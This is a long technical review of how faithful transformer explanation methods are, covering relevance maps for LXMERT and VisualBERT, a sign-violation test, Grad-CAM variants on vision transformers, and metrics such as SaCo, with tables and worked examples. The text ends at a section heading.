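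The superscript in N_ttᵀ means that the matrix's rows and columns are swapped. The class token's new image scores therefore include the image attention of other text tokens, weighted by how much each had earlier drawn on the class token. In the self-attention rule, the class token instead collects scores from the tokens it draws on.

LXMERT's class token is the first text token, so the text scores come from the first row of R_tt and the image scores from the first row of R_ti.

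### Removing question words and image regions

Chefer and colleagues tested the maps on visual question answering, where a model answers a question about an image by choosing from a fixed list of answers. They computed relevance maps for 10,000 random samples and then removed the tokens of one modality step by step, once from the most to the least relevant and once in reverse. At each step they measured accuracy. A good ranking should keep accuracy high when the least relevant tokens go first and make it fall quickly when the most relevant go first. These are the areas under the accuracy curves for LXMERT, in percent:

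| Tokens removed | 2021 method | 2020 method | Last layer's attention | Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image, least relevant first (higher is better) | 63.24 | 61.46 | 61.34 | 58.64 |
| Image, most relevant first (lower is better) | 51.10 | 52.75 | 54.17 | 57.23 |
| Text, least relevant first (higher is better) | 48.70 | 48.24 | 38.32 | 32.05 |
| Text, most relevant first (lower is better) | 21.61 | 21.68 | 32.56 | 39.29 |

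The 2021 method has the best result in every row. Its lead over the 2020 method is very small for text, because both use essentially the same self-attention update. The lead is larger for images, but the 2020 method had no rule for cross-attention, and the comparison used only the last cross-attention layer for it. Rollout did badly on text. Accuracy fell faster when the words it ranked lowest were removed first than when the words it ranked highest were, so reversing its ranking would have given a better result.

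For VisualBERT, which has only self-attention, the 2020 and 2021 methods again gave similar results, though the 2021 method was clearly better in the text test. Adding LRP to the 2021 method made no useful difference on LXMERT either. This supports using the simpler product of gradient and attention, at least for ranking tokens.

Chefer and colleagues also tried dropping the first term from every update in their rule, so that R ← R + Ā R became R ← Ā R. The areas for the two removal orders became almost identical, at 60.41 and 60.40 for images and 41.72 both times for text, so the scores no longer gave a usable ranking. In the two-layer example, this change would delete all the direct contributions and leave only the 0.2 that reached the patch through the word. Removing the row normalisation mattered much less. The area for images was 62.49 instead of 63.24 when the least relevant regions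 went first, and 50.60 instead of 51.10, a slight improvement, when the most relevant went first. They thought the effect was mild because LXMERT uses only 36 image regions, and the top one is usually the same either way.

On images alone, the differences from rollout are smaller. Using ViT, a vision transformer that divides an image into patches, Chefer and colleagues masked between 10% and 90% of the pixels of images from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes:

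| Ranking | Least relevant first (higher is better) | Most relevant first (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 method | 54.61 | 17.32 |
| 2020 method | 54.16 | 17.03 |
| Rollout | 53.10 | 20.05 |
| Last layer's attention | 45.55 | 23.99 |

Rollout ignores the class but still comes within 1.5 points when the least relevant pixels are removed first. This may be because many ImageNet pictures show a single large object, so a map of what stands out is already useful. Accumulating over layers seems to add little to the 2020 method, which scored 52.43 and 18.01 with only the attention layer closest to the output, one or two points worse than with all layers. Chefer and colleagues concluded that most of the method's advantage came from combining relevance with gradients. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) notes that several later methods for vision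 transformers have also used gradients.

### Agreement with object outlines and human annotations

The 2021 method's largest reported advantage is on DETR, a transformer that detects objects in images. Each of DETR's output tokens can represent one object and draws on the image through cross-attention, so the method can produce a separate heat map over the image for each detected object. Chefer and colleagues turned these heat maps into masks and compared them with the objects' true outlines in 5,000 photographs. The average precision was 13.1 for the 2021 method, 7.2 for the 2020 method, 5.6 for the last layer's attention and 0.1 for rollout.

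These figures depend on a lenient setting. Chefer and colleagues lowered the required overlap between a mask and the true outline from 0.5 to 0.2 and left out small objects, arguing that DETR produces only rough boxes and that explanation methods aren't designed to draw masks. With a stricter threshold, the other methods did only slightly better than chance, and the 2021 method scored only two to three times chance.

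The test also measures how well a map matches an object's outline, which is different from faithfulness. If DETR recognises a cat by its ears, a faithful map might highlight only the ears, and it would score badly against the outline of the whole animal. The 2020 paper acknowledges that it is unclear whether a map should cover all of an object or only the places that determine the label.

A text experiment in the same paper had a similar problem. It compared the highest-scoring words in film reviews with passages that people had marked as reasons for the verdict. The annotators marked complete sentences, which favoured a version of LRP that highlighted both positive and negative words in a sentence regardless of class, although this would be wrong in an explanation of one class. The 2020 method still scored higher.

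### The split between text and image

Chefer and colleagues did not report what share of the relevance belonged to each modality, and their removal tests cannot validate such shares because each test removed tokens from only one modality. As with the news photograph, multiplying all the image scores by ten would change the split between text and image but none of the numbers in the table for LXMERT.

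The row normalisation shows that this is a practical problem. Suppose the image tokens have drawn little on one another, so that the accumulated scores in each row of R_ii, excluding the identity, sum to 0.05. Without normalisation, multiplying by R_ii increases the total of the image scores by 5%. With normalisation, it doubles the total, because every row of N_ii sums to 2. The self-attention updates apply no such factor to the text scores in R_tt. If the two modalities would have equal totals without normalisation, normalising in this one step would raise the image's share from 50% to 66%. The choice between the two versions hardly affected the results of the removal tests.

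VisualBERT avoids part of this problem because the same rule produces all the scores in its single map. But the total for each modality still depends on the scale of the logits and on how negative scores are treated.

Removing an entire modality would be more informative about its contribution. Every removal test ends with that step, where the ranking of tokens no longer matters. Chefer and colleagues observed that accuracy never reached zero, since the model could often give a reasonable answer from the other modality alone. The missing modality may still have contributed to the model's original answers. A model that sees only the question "Is the man wearing a hat?" has a fair chance of being right if it answers "yes", even if it relies on the image whenever it has one.

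The areas for LXMERT give some indication of the balance between text and images. Averaged over the two removal orders, they are about 57 for images and 35 for text, so removing question words lowered accuracy more than removing image regions. These figures measure accuracy over thousands of questions, and a question with half its words missing may be unanswerable. Chefer and colleagues could still have checked whether the relevance maps also gave text the larger total, but they reported no such comparison.

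### Weighting the residual connection

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability by Weighted Relevance Accumulation*, objected that the update R ← R + Ā R does not consider how much a token's previous state and the new information from attention matter to the output. They replaced it with a weighted average:

R ← α R + β Ā R, with α + β = 1

To find α, they multiply the token vectors before attention by their gradients, do the same for the output of attention, and set negative products to zero. α is the average share that comes from the vectors before attention. A layer whose attention hardly affects the prediction therefore changes the map very little. Each layer has one α for all its tokens.

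They also normalise each row of Ā to sum to 1 and keep text and image in one joint map, even for models with cross-attention. The class token's scores then add up to 100%, and doubling the logits no longer changes them. But normalising discards the overall size of each row's scores, so a row of very small scores counts as much as a row of large ones.

In the two-layer example, setting α and β to 0.5 gives the class token a final row of (0.25, 0.42, 0.33). The patch's share of the total for word and patch rises from 30% under the 2021 rule to 44%, with the same attention weights and gradients.

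Huang and colleagues tested their method on their own model, which combined frozen text and image encoders with a small trained transformer. It answered about 65% of questions correctly, compared with 72.5% for LXMERT. In a test on question words, the calculated weights gave a better ranking than fixed weights of 0.5. They reported better rankings than the 2021 method for text, but for images they claimed an improvement only over rollout. They again masked words and image patches in separate runs, so their results are no reason to prefer 44% to 30%.

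## Nine explanation methods tested for the right sign

The removal tests on LXMERT and VisualBERT show whether a relevance map puts tokens in a useful order, but not whether a token with positive relevance raises the score of the predicted class. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) tested this directly in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*. They hold that a faithful explanation must at least give each token a score whose size matches how much the token matters and whose sign matches the direction in which it moves the prediction. They argue that earlier evaluations covered only the size.

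One example is a Yelp review that mentions "good service" but also "horrible garbage". The model predicts a negative rating. Because attention weights are never negative, a heat map of attention marks both phrases as support for that rating.

### The violation test

The test has three steps:

1. Score all tokens of an input and pick the one with the largest absolute score.
2. Remove that token and record how far the model's confidence falls. Confidence is the probability of the class that the model originally predicted.
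3. Count a violation if the score is positive and confidence rises, or if the score is negative and confidence falls.

The violation rate is the share of inputs with a violation. Liu and colleagues meant it as a minimum standard, since the most prominent token in an explanation should at least have the right sign. For a method that never gives negative scores, the rate is how often confidence rises when the top token is removed.

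The tests covered nine explanation methods, eight architectures and nine datasets. Four of the architectures combine a recurrent or convolutional encoder with one of two attention formulas, and were tested on seven text datasets, including Yelp reviews and AGNews articles. The other four answered questions about images from VQA 2.0 and GQA. Of these, StrongBaseline and BUTD are older models with attention over image regions, and VisualBERT and LXMERT are transformers.

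The nine methods include raw attention, attention times gradient, rollout, and the 2020 and 2021 methods of Chefer and colleagues. On the transformers, attention times gradient used only the last attention layer, while the 2021 method accumulated the same product over all layers.

Liu and colleagues removed tokens in three ways and averaged the results. They shortened the input by deleting the token, zeroed the attention to it, or replaced it with a mask token (for an image region, a vector of zeros).

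### Violation rates

These are the average violation rates from the paper's appendix:

| Method | Six non-transformer models | VisualBERT and LXMERT |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.425 | 0.468 |
| Raw attention | 0.309 | 0.454 |
| Attention times length of the value vector | 0.244 | 0.423 |
| Input times gradient | 0.121 | 0.501 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.095 | 0.419 |
| Attention times gradient | 0.069 | 0.287 |
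| Layer-wise relevance propagation, last layer | – | 0.461 |
| Rollout | – | 0.434 |
| 2020 method | – | 0.265 |
| 2021 method | – | 0.212 |

On the non-transformer models, attention times gradient has the lowest rate of top tokens with the wrong sign. On the transformers, the three methods that multiply by attention gradients do clearly better than the other six, which perform close to random scores. Even the best method on the transformers picks a top token with the wrong sign in about one input in five.

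The rates also varied between models. Integrated gradients had a rate of 4% on BUTD and 23% on one of the convolutional models.

Liu and colleagues state that the rate for attention times gradient rises by 14% on transformers. The averages show a larger rise, from 0.069 to 0.287, or 22 percentage points. The 2021 method's 0.212 is 14 points above 0.069, so the 14% figure may refer to that method.

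They suspected that the transformers did worse because they have more layers. To test this, they added nonlinear layers to the recurrent and convolutional models and measured the violation rates again on Yelp and on SST, another sentiment dataset. Violations became more frequent with depth for almost all methods on both datasets. This is plausible because a gradient describes the effect of a small change, while removal is a large change, and each added nonlinear layer can increase the difference between their effects. But they did not test transformers of different depths.

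The two columns of the table also cover different tasks. The appendix has results for 30 combinations of dataset and non-transformer model, 28 of them on text. Both transformers were tested only on questions about images, so the results provide little evidence about transformers that classify text alone.

### Separating the sign from the choice of token

Liu and colleagues then took attention times gradient apart. One version kept only the gradient's sign and another kept only its absolute value. Where each token has a single attention weight, the four scores differ in just two respects, which token they rank first and how they choose its sign:

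| Score | Token tested | Sign | Yelp | AGNews | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Largest attention | Always positive | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Attention times sign of gradient | Largest attention | From gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Attention times absolute gradient | Largest product | Always positive | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Attention times gradient | Largest product | From gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

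Adding the gradient's sign to raw attention doesn't change which token is tested, but it cuts the violation rate on Yelp from 0.31 to 0.16, so the signs are informative. They are even more accurate for the tokens with the largest product of gradient and attention. On Yelp, removing such a token raised confidence in 15% of cases, and the signed score was wrong in only 2% of all cases, so it was correctly negative in at least 13%. On VQA 2.0, removal raised confidence in 25% of cases, and the same calculation shows that the score was correctly negative in at least 19%.

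Liu and colleagues concluded that a method must be able to identify polarity, and they blamed the poor results of raw attention on its lack of negative scores. Their figures only partly support this. Attention times the absolute gradient has no negative scores either, but its violation rates are slightly lower than those of the sign-only version on Yelp and VQA 2.0 and much lower on AGNews. The 2021 method also sets negative products to zero, and it did best on the transformers. A method can avoid many violations by choosing a token that supports the prediction, without identifying evidence against it.

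The low rates of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.06 are probably not rates for transformers. Liu and colleagues do not name the models behind this comparison, but in their appendix they report Yelp and AGNews results only for the recurrent and convolutional models, and VQA 2.0 results for all four image models. If the 0.06 were an average over all four, VisualBERT and LXMERT could average at most about 0.12 on VQA 2.0. They would then need about 0.45 on GQA, almost as bad as random scores, to reach their overall average of 0.287. The VQA 2.0 column therefore most likely covers only StrongBaseline and BUTD. If so, questions about images do not by themselves cause high violation rates.

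### How a sign can be wrong in a single layer

A signed score can have the wrong sign even in a one-layer classifier, although this argument is not in the paper by Liu and colleagues. In the news photograph example, token k has a score of a_k s_k, but deleting it and rescaling the other weights lowers the logit y by a_k (s_k − y) / (1 − a_k). The score has the sign of s_k and the removal effect has the sign of s_k − y, so they have opposite signs whenever s_k lies between 0 and y.

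Suppose a review contains two words, "superb" with a value of 4 and "decent" with a value of 1, and each has an attention weight of 0.5. The logit for "positive" is 2.5. The score of "decent" is +0.5, but removing the word raises the logit to 4, because "decent" takes attention away from a much more positive word.

The violation test would miss this error, because it would remove only "superb", which has the larger score, 2. It would catch the error if "decent" had an attention weight of 0.85 and "superb" 0.15. "Decent" would then have the larger score, 0.85 against 0.6, and removing it would raise the logit from 1.45 to 4.

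The sign also depends on how the network stores a constant, so a word can have opposite signs in two networks that behave identically. If we subtract 2 from both values and add 2 to the readout, the logit stays the same for every input, and after every removal with rescaling, because the attention weights always add up to 1. But the value of "decent" becomes −1, and its score changes from +0.5 to −0.5.

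Taking the gradient at an earlier point solves this problem in the one-layer model. If z_k is the query-key score before the softmax, then

∂y/∂z_k = a_k (s_k − y)

This has the same sign as the removal effect, because raising z_k takes attention from the other tokens. In the example with equal weights, it gives "superb" +0.75 and "decent" −0.75. However, these scores always sum to zero over all tokens. With text and images, the image total would always be the negative of the text total, so the scores could not give a percentage for each modality.

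Disagreement also arises because Liu and colleagues measured confidence, while many methods explain the logit. Suppose two classes have logits of 3 and 2, which gives the first a probability of 0.73. If removing a token lowers the logits to 2.5 and 0.5, the probability rises to 0.88. The token raised the predicted class's logit, but it raised the other class's logit more. In VQA 2.0, where the models choose among 3,130 answers, removing a token can change many competing logits.

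### Why standard metrics miss sign errors

Liu and colleagues compared their test with four common metrics. Sufficiency is the confidence the model loses when only the top tokens remain, and comprehensiveness is the confidence it loses when those tokens are removed. The third metric is the area under the model's performance curve as more of the top tokens are removed. The fourth is the rank correlation between the absolute scores and the size of the changes in the model's output.

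They applied raw attention, attention times gradient and integrated gradients to LXMERT on GQA. They drew equal numbers of inputs at violation levels from 0 to 1 and compared the distributions of each metric across levels. The distributions were very similar, even between levels 0 and 1.

Rank correlation cannot detect a wrong sign because it uses absolute values. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness keep the direction of the change in confidence, but they average over many removed tokens. Liu and colleagues found that lower-ranked tokens often had the right sign, which can hide an error at the top. For example, removing the top 5% of tokens might raise confidence by 0.02, while removing the top 10%, 20% and 50% lowers it by 0.10, 0.25 and 0.55. The average drop is still 0.22, a better comprehensiveness than most methods reached on the transformers.

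The averages for the transformers show how much the choice of metric matters:

| Metric | Raw attention | Attention times gradient | 2021 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance curve (lower is better) | 0.477 | 0.538 | 0.451 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.150 | 0.145 | 0.093 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.136 | 0.127 | 0.318 |
| Rank correlation (higher is better) | 0.360 | 0.131 | 0.434 |
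| Violation rate (lower is better) | 0.454 | 0.287 | 0.212 |

Raw attention beats attention times gradient on three of the four standard metrics, but its violation rate is much higher. Someone who relied on the standard metrics could choose raw attention and then misread evidence against a class as support for it. The 2021 method is best in every row, so the standard metrics and the violation rate do not always conflict.

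### Does the result depend on how a token is removed?

The most serious objection is that "removing a token" can mean several things, and the right sign may change with the choice. The two-word review shows this. These are the logits after removing "decent", which started at 2.5:

| How "decent" is removed | New logit | Does the score of +0.5 have the right sign? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it and rescale the attention weights | 4.0 | No |
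| Set its weight to zero without rescaling | 2.0 | Yes |
| Replace it with a filler of value 0 and equal attention | 2.0 | Yes |
| Replace it with a filler of value 2 and equal attention | 3.0 | No |

Without rescaling, the logit falls by exactly a_k s_k, so in this model the score always has the right sign. If a filler replaces the word and receives the same attention, the logit falls by a_k times the difference between the word's value and the filler's. Lopardo and colleagues proved a related result for LIME, which replaces words with a token for unknown words. In their one-layer model, a word's LIME coefficient approximately depends on its attention times value minus the same product for the replacement token. A word whose product is close to the replacement's gets a coefficient near zero, so they advise choosing the replacement carefully.

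Real models also react to how unusual an altered input is. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives the example of a BERT model trained to classify single words by sentiment. Each explanation replaces the word with a mask token and measures the change in the model's confidence. The mask token never appeared in the training data, so the prediction for it depends largely on the random starting weights and the training settings. The measured change is real, but it is misleading as an explanation because people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data.

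Hase and colleagues propose also training the model on a copy of each text with most of its words randomly removed and the label unchanged. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. They found that some ways of removing words produce less unusual inputs than others, but that the change in training helped much more.

Liu and colleagues cite this work for their three removal methods, but they describe no such training. Replying to the objection, they acknowledge that measuring changes in confidence is a limitation and may have affected their results to some extent. They answer that they used several removal methods, which earlier work had found promising, and that errors from a model's own biases are unavoidable in current evaluations. They also point to their comparison on LXMERT, where scores and measured effects agreed closely across the tokens in inputs without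 violations. When there were violations, attention times gradient sometimes gave its most negative score to a token that strongly supported the prediction.

The reply is only partly convincing. Using three methods makes it less likely that one odd filler produced the whole result, but averaging their results hides any disagreement between them. An average rate of 0.06 could come from 0.06 under each method, or from 0.18 under one and zero under the other two, and separate rates would show which. The large gap between raw attention and attention times gradient is harder to dismiss, because both were tested with the same three methods on the same models.

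### Small effects and single tokens

The test measures only the direction of the change in confidence, so a rise from 0.900 to 0.901 counts as much as a rise from 0.5 to 0.9. If removing a token hardly changes the confidence, small irregularities in the model may determine the direction, and the violation rate will move towards one half. A method can therefore do badly by picking unimportant tokens, even if its signs are usually right for important ones.

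This probably explains part of the high rates on the transformers. Removing the top tokens by attention times gradient lowered confidence by an average of 0.359 in the non-transformer models but only 0.127 in VisualBERT and LXMERT. Several overlapping image regions may also show the same object, so removing one changes little. Counting only changes above a minimum size would help separate wrong signs from unimportant tokens, although the strongly supportive tokens with negative scores on LXMERT suggest that some of the errors are real.

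Testing one token per input is reasonable for a minimum standard, but the violation rate is not the share of all tokens with the wrong sign. Nor does it show whether a modality's signed total is correct. Suppose the top image region has a score of +0.5 and nine others have +0.1 each, for a total of +1.4. If only the top region's sign is right, the input passes the test, but correcting the other nine signs changes the total to −0.4.

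## Vision transformers: variants of one formula and how they are tested

An image classifier takes only images, so its scores don't need to be split between text and image. Two papers can still apply an explanation method of the same name to the same vision transformer (ViT) and photograph and get different heat maps, because the name does not specify several steps of the calculation.

### What "Grad-CAM on a ViT" can mean

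Grad-CAM, one of the most widely used ways of making heat maps, comes from convolutional networks. These networks store an image as a stack of channels, and each channel A_k is a grid of numbers with the same layout as the image. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score y over the grid to get a weight for each channel, adds up the weighted channels and sets negative results to zero:

α_k = mean over grid positions of ∂y/∂A_k

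map = (Σ_k α_k A_k)⁺

A ViT has no such grids, and the formula does not determine which of its internal tables should take the place of A_k. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, set out the choices that someone has to make:

- which layer to use, and which table within it: the token vectors after the first normalisation, the attention weights, the output of each head, the vectors after the second normalisation, the output of the feed-forward network, or the output of the whole layer
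- which score to differentiate, for example a class logit, a training loss or a score for how well an image matches a text
- whether the weights α_k come from the class token's gradient or from the average over all patches
- whether to add up the heads before or after setting negative values to zero
- how to leave out the class token and arrange the remaining scores as an image

For a standard ViT, these choices allow well over 100 plausible maps of one photograph. Wall and colleagues computed many of them for a picture of a terrier. Some highlighted the dog, others its surroundings, and a few looked almost like a negative of the dog. Middle layers often gave more convincing maps than the last layer. Maps from the last layer could be nearly blank when the weights came from the patches, because the classifier reads only the class token there, so the gradients for the other tokens vanish.

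Some of these choices can reverse the ranking of patches. Suppose one head gives two patches attention weights of 0.6 and 0.2, with gradients of −1 and +3. Grad-CAM averages the gradients first, which gives +1, so the patches score 0.6 and 0.2. Gradient-times-attention multiplies each weight by its own gradient, so the first patch gets −0.6, which is set to 0, and the second gets 0.6. Wall and colleagues found several papers that used gradient-times-attention and called it Grad-CAM.

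The audit covered 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to a ViT, found by searching three open collections in April 2026 and screening about 550 candidates. Only 26 papers (15%) justified the adaptation or explicitly built on earlier work that had applied Grad-CAM to ViTs. Another 101 (58%) cited only the original method or others designed for convolutional networks, 17 cited only a software library, and 13 cited nothing. The remaining 18 cited suitable work but didn't state whether they had used its method. These figures describe only what the papers report. A poorly described map may still be faithful, but readers cannot reproduce it or check how its makers chose it.

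The 26 better-documented papers contained 13 distinct adaptations of Grad-CAM. Chefer and colleagues used one such adaptation as a baseline in their 2020 paper and described it as the best way they had found to apply Grad-CAM. Beating that baseline is evidence against only that version on a ViT, and other versions might do better or worse.

There are more choices when a model also takes text as input, as in 54 of the 175 papers. In a cross-attention layer where words supply the queries, most tables have one row per word, and only the normalised image vectors and the attention weights still follow the layout of the image. The attention weights give a separate image map for each word, so a paper also has to state which word's map it used or how it averaged the maps.

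### Full and absolute gradients

Suppose everyone agrees to use the attention weights and the logit. The sign of the gradient is still a choice. The 2021 relevance-map rule keeps only positive products, and *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* compares this with two alternatives on ViT-Base. The full version keeps the gradient as it is, and the absolute version removes its sign:

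full: mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)

absolute: mean over heads of (|∇A| ⊙ A)

The absolute version highlighted every object the model had learned to recognise, whichever class was the target. The gradient still comes from one class's logit, so that class affects the gradient's magnitude even after the sign is removed. The maps therefore still depend on the classifier, although the paper treats them as showing what the transformer attends to without the classifier's influence.

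The full version did well on photographs with two kinds of animal. In a picture of a zebra and an elephant, the target animal got positive scores and the other got negative ones, with less noise in the background than in the 2021 method's maps. It failed on photographs of a single object, where the scores sometimes pointed to the background. The paper's explanation is that all 1,000 classes then depend on the same region, and no single rival class gives the negative scores a clear direction.

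The suggested remedy is to introduce a competing class, either by adding a second object to the image or by changing the score to be differentiated. One such score is (l₁ − l₂) / l₁, where l₁ and l₂ are the logits of the two classes. If the logits are 10 and 2, its gradient is 0.02 times the gradient of l₁ minus 0.1 times the gradient of l₂, so the competing class gets five times the weight of the class under study. A plain difference of logits would weight them equally.

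The paper supports these findings with heat maps of example images. Such maps can show that a method separates two animals, but a removal test is needed to establish that the classifier depends on the highlighted patches. The full version also has the problem described earlier, that two negative scores multiply to give a positive one, which looks like support.

### Leaving out early layers

Methods also differ in which layers they include. *SkipPLUS* (Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2024) found that several methods developed for text did poorly on images because they multiplied small numbers from layer to layer until the product was close to zero. One of them produced nearly empty maps on ViT-Base and did worse than a random ranking. Another method, DecompX, carries scores forward from a starting layer to the output, and its maps became noisy when it started in the early layers.

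Their solution was to run a method several times, each time treating a later layer's tokens as the input, and add up the maps. SkipPLUS starts from the middle of the network:

map = Σ from l = m to L−1 of M(f_l, x_l), with m = L/2 rounded up

Here M is any attribution method, f_l is the part of the model from layer l onwards, and x_l is the set of token vectors that enter it. In a 12-layer model with layers numbered from 0, this adds six maps, one for each layer from 6 to 11.

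Mehri and colleagues tested explanation methods on three models. ViT-Base and the larger EVA Large classified 5,000 ImageNet photographs, and a third model sorted 2,000 bone X-rays into normal and abnormal. The researchers deleted patches from the sequence instead of painting them grey, and kept the position codes of the remaining patches. DecompX with SkipPLUS came first in every test except the insertion test on EVA Large, where a relative of gradient-times-attention did best. That method multiplies each token's vector by its gradient and by the attention the token receives, then adds the results over all layers. The 2021 method, previously the best available, fell behind Grad-CAM on EVA Large, so a good result on one ViT may not carry over to another.

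Methods that did well in the insertion tests, which restore patches, tended to do worse in the deletion tests, which remove them. Even a random order did well in the insertion tests, though badly in the deletion tests, because a ViT can recognise many objects from scattered patches. Methods that did better in the deletion tests also tended to produce maps that matched the objects' outlines more closely.

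Ali, Raza and colleagues (2026), in *FocusViT*, choose the starting layer by measurement. For each layer they compute

Σ_h w_h (A_h ⊙ ∇A_h)⁺

where w_h is head h's share of the total absolute gradient in that layer. They add the maps from a starting layer to the last, and pick the starting layer that gives the best insertion or deletion result on validation images. The gradient enters this formula twice, so a head with the same attention weights but gradients twice as large as another's has four times its influence. Adding layers also leaves out whatever reaches the class token through other tokens, as in the earlier two-layer example.

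The paper is also unclear about which gradient it uses, one of the choices on the audit's list. It describes the gradient of the class logit in one place and the gradient of the loss in others. If the loss is the cross-entropy used in training, which falls as the correct class becomes more probable, most signs are reversed, and setting negative products to zero would keep the evidence against the class.

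Ali and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-Base on five image collections (flowers, pets, dogs, indoor scenes and the mixed objects of Caltech-101) and compared FocusViT with five other methods. One test, faithfulness correlation, replaces random groups of pixels or patches with a neutral value and correlates each group's total score with the resulting fall in the model's output. FocusViT had the highest correlation on every collection, but the values were only 0.034 to 0.156, and even the highest accounts for only about 2% of the variation in the measured effects. FocusViT also came first in a combined score, the area that four test results enclose on a radar chart, but this area depends on the order of the axes.

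### Randomising the weights and retraining

A map can look right even if it doesn't depend on what the model learned. To check for this, testers replace the trained weights with random ones, recompute the map for the same image and compare the two maps. If they are nearly the same, the map probably reflects edges or other features of the image rather than the model's training, so low similarity counts as a pass. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* also lists a version of this test that randomises the labels.

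The FocusViT experiments included the weight test. The table gives the range over the five collections. Input sensitivity measures how much a map changes when the image changes very slightly. SHAP estimates the average effect of adding each part of the input to many combinations of the other parts.

| Method | Similarity after randomising weights (lower is better) | Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | Input sensitivity (lower is better) |
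|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.000–0.000 | 0.000–0.002 | 10.0–58.6 |
| LIME | 0.000–0.185 | 0.000–0.004 | 3.7–34.3 |
| FocusViT | 0.002–0.193 | 0.034–0.156 | 1.0–1.3 |
| Rollout | 0.001–0.398 | 0.000–0.046 | 1.0–1.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.158–0.371 | 0.000–0.029 | 1.0–1.4 |
| Chefer and colleagues' 2020 method | 0.110–0.417 | 0.006–0.032 | 1.0–1.3 |

SHAP did best in the weight test and worst or nearly worst in the other two. A method that returned random noise would produce the same pattern, since two maps of noise are never similar. In the weight test, FocusViT beat Grad-CAM and the 2020 method on all five collections and beat rollout on four. Ali and colleagues interpret the low scores as stability when the weights change, but this reverses the purpose of the test. They set no threshold for a pass, so the scores can only be used to compare methods. Rollout's low scores on two collections also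 show that a method can react to the weights while ignoring the class.

Retraining after removal addresses a different problem, which is that images with missing parts are unfamiliar to the original classifier. The tester deletes the highest-scoring parts of every training and test image, for example the top 30%, then trains a new classifier on what remains and measures its accuracy. If the deleted parts held the evidence, the new classifier should do badly even though it was trained on images with gaps. Retraining has the same drawbacks here as it does for text.

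Removing parts of an image adds another difficulty, because the shape of a gap can reveal what was removed. If a map outlines every bird exactly, the new classifier can learn to recognise birds from bird-shaped holes, and the accurate map gets a bad result. A removal test called ROAD (remove and debias) is designed to reduce this bias without retraining. Mehri and colleagues and the FocusViT paper use other tests, so their results don't show how their methods would do after retraining.

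### Do larger scores go with larger effects?

Deletion tests remove patches cumulatively, so the lowest-ranked tenth of an image disappears only after everything else has gone. The results therefore show little about the separate effect of each part. *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Šula, 2026) explains and uses a test called SaCo, which divides the patches into equal groups by score and removes one group at a time from the intact image. It then compares every pair of groups. A pair counts in favour of the map if removing the higher-scoring group has the larger effect, and against it otherwise. Each pair's weight is the difference between its two scores.

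Suppose three groups have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and removing them lowers the probability of the class by 0.2, 0.3 and 0.05. The first two groups are in the wrong order, because removing the second has the larger effect, so the difference between their scores counts as −0.3. The other two pairs are in the right order and count as +0.5 and +0.2. SaCo is the sum divided by the total weight, (−0.3 + 0.5 + 0.2) / 1.0 = 0.4, on a scale from −1 to 1. Multiplying every score by ten would not change the result, but squaring the scores would lower it to about 0.23 while preserving their order, so SaCo depends on the relative sizes of the scores as well as their ranking.

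Šula used SaCo to test an extension of the 2021 method. It adds a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a token's vector x as a much longer list of features f, most of them zero. Individual features often respond to something recognisable, such as fur or faces. A matrix D converts the features back into an approximation of x. If g is the gradient of the class logit with respect to x, each patch gets the score

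s = Σ_k f_k (Dᵀg)_k

which is high when active features push the logit up. Šula measures how far each score lies from the median patch and converts this into a factor between 1/c and c, with c set to 10 or 50. These factors multiply the gradient-times-attention scores of the patches in three chosen layers, so the features adjust the attention scores without replacing them.

The thesis tested the method on chest X-rays and endoscopy images, using a fine-tuned ViT for each, and on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, using the image-text model CLIP. As a control, Šula shuffled the columns of D, which breaks the link between each feature and its direction. Pixel flipping is a deletion test that replaces patches with the image's average value.

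| Images | Method | SaCo (higher is better) | Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | Pixel flipping (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 2021 method | 0.459 | 0.309 | 93.17 |
| | with features | 0.507 | 0.442 | 83.06 |
| | with shuffled features | 0.434 | 0.319 | 96.66 |
| Endoscopy | 2021 method | 0.504 | 0.479 | 94.50 |
| | with features | 0.656 | 0.525 | 92.82 |
| | with shuffled features | 0.567 | 0.480 | 95.44 |
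| ImageNet | 2021 method | 0.250 | 0.314 | 8.83 |
| | with features | 0.337 | 0.358 | 8.52 |
| | with shuffled features | 0.242 | 0.250 | 9.70 |

The features improved all nine results, although the gain in pixel flipping on endoscopy was not statistically significant. How the shuffled version compares with the 2021 method depends on the test. On endoscopy, it does better in SaCo, ties in faithfulness correlation and does worse in pixel flipping. Šula cites earlier findings that four common metrics had an average correlation of 0.48 with one another, but that SaCo's correlation with them was only about 0.2.

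Šula concludes that the improvement requires meaningful features. This seems plausible for some photographs. For the class "academic gown", the method lowered the scores of patches with faces. But it also suppressed the fur of a giant panda, which a map for the class "giant panda" should probably highlight.

The results may have a simpler explanation, because the score is close to g·x, the patch's own vector times its gradient, which requires no autoencoder. Rearranging the sum gives s = g·(Df), where Df is the autoencoder's approximation of x, apart from a constant. In the two medical models, the autoencoders reproduced between 89% and 99% of the variance of x. The shuffled control cannot rule out this explanation, because shuffling D also ruins the approximation of x. Testing g·x directly would show whether the features contribute anything of their own.

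### Why the scores do not add up to the logit

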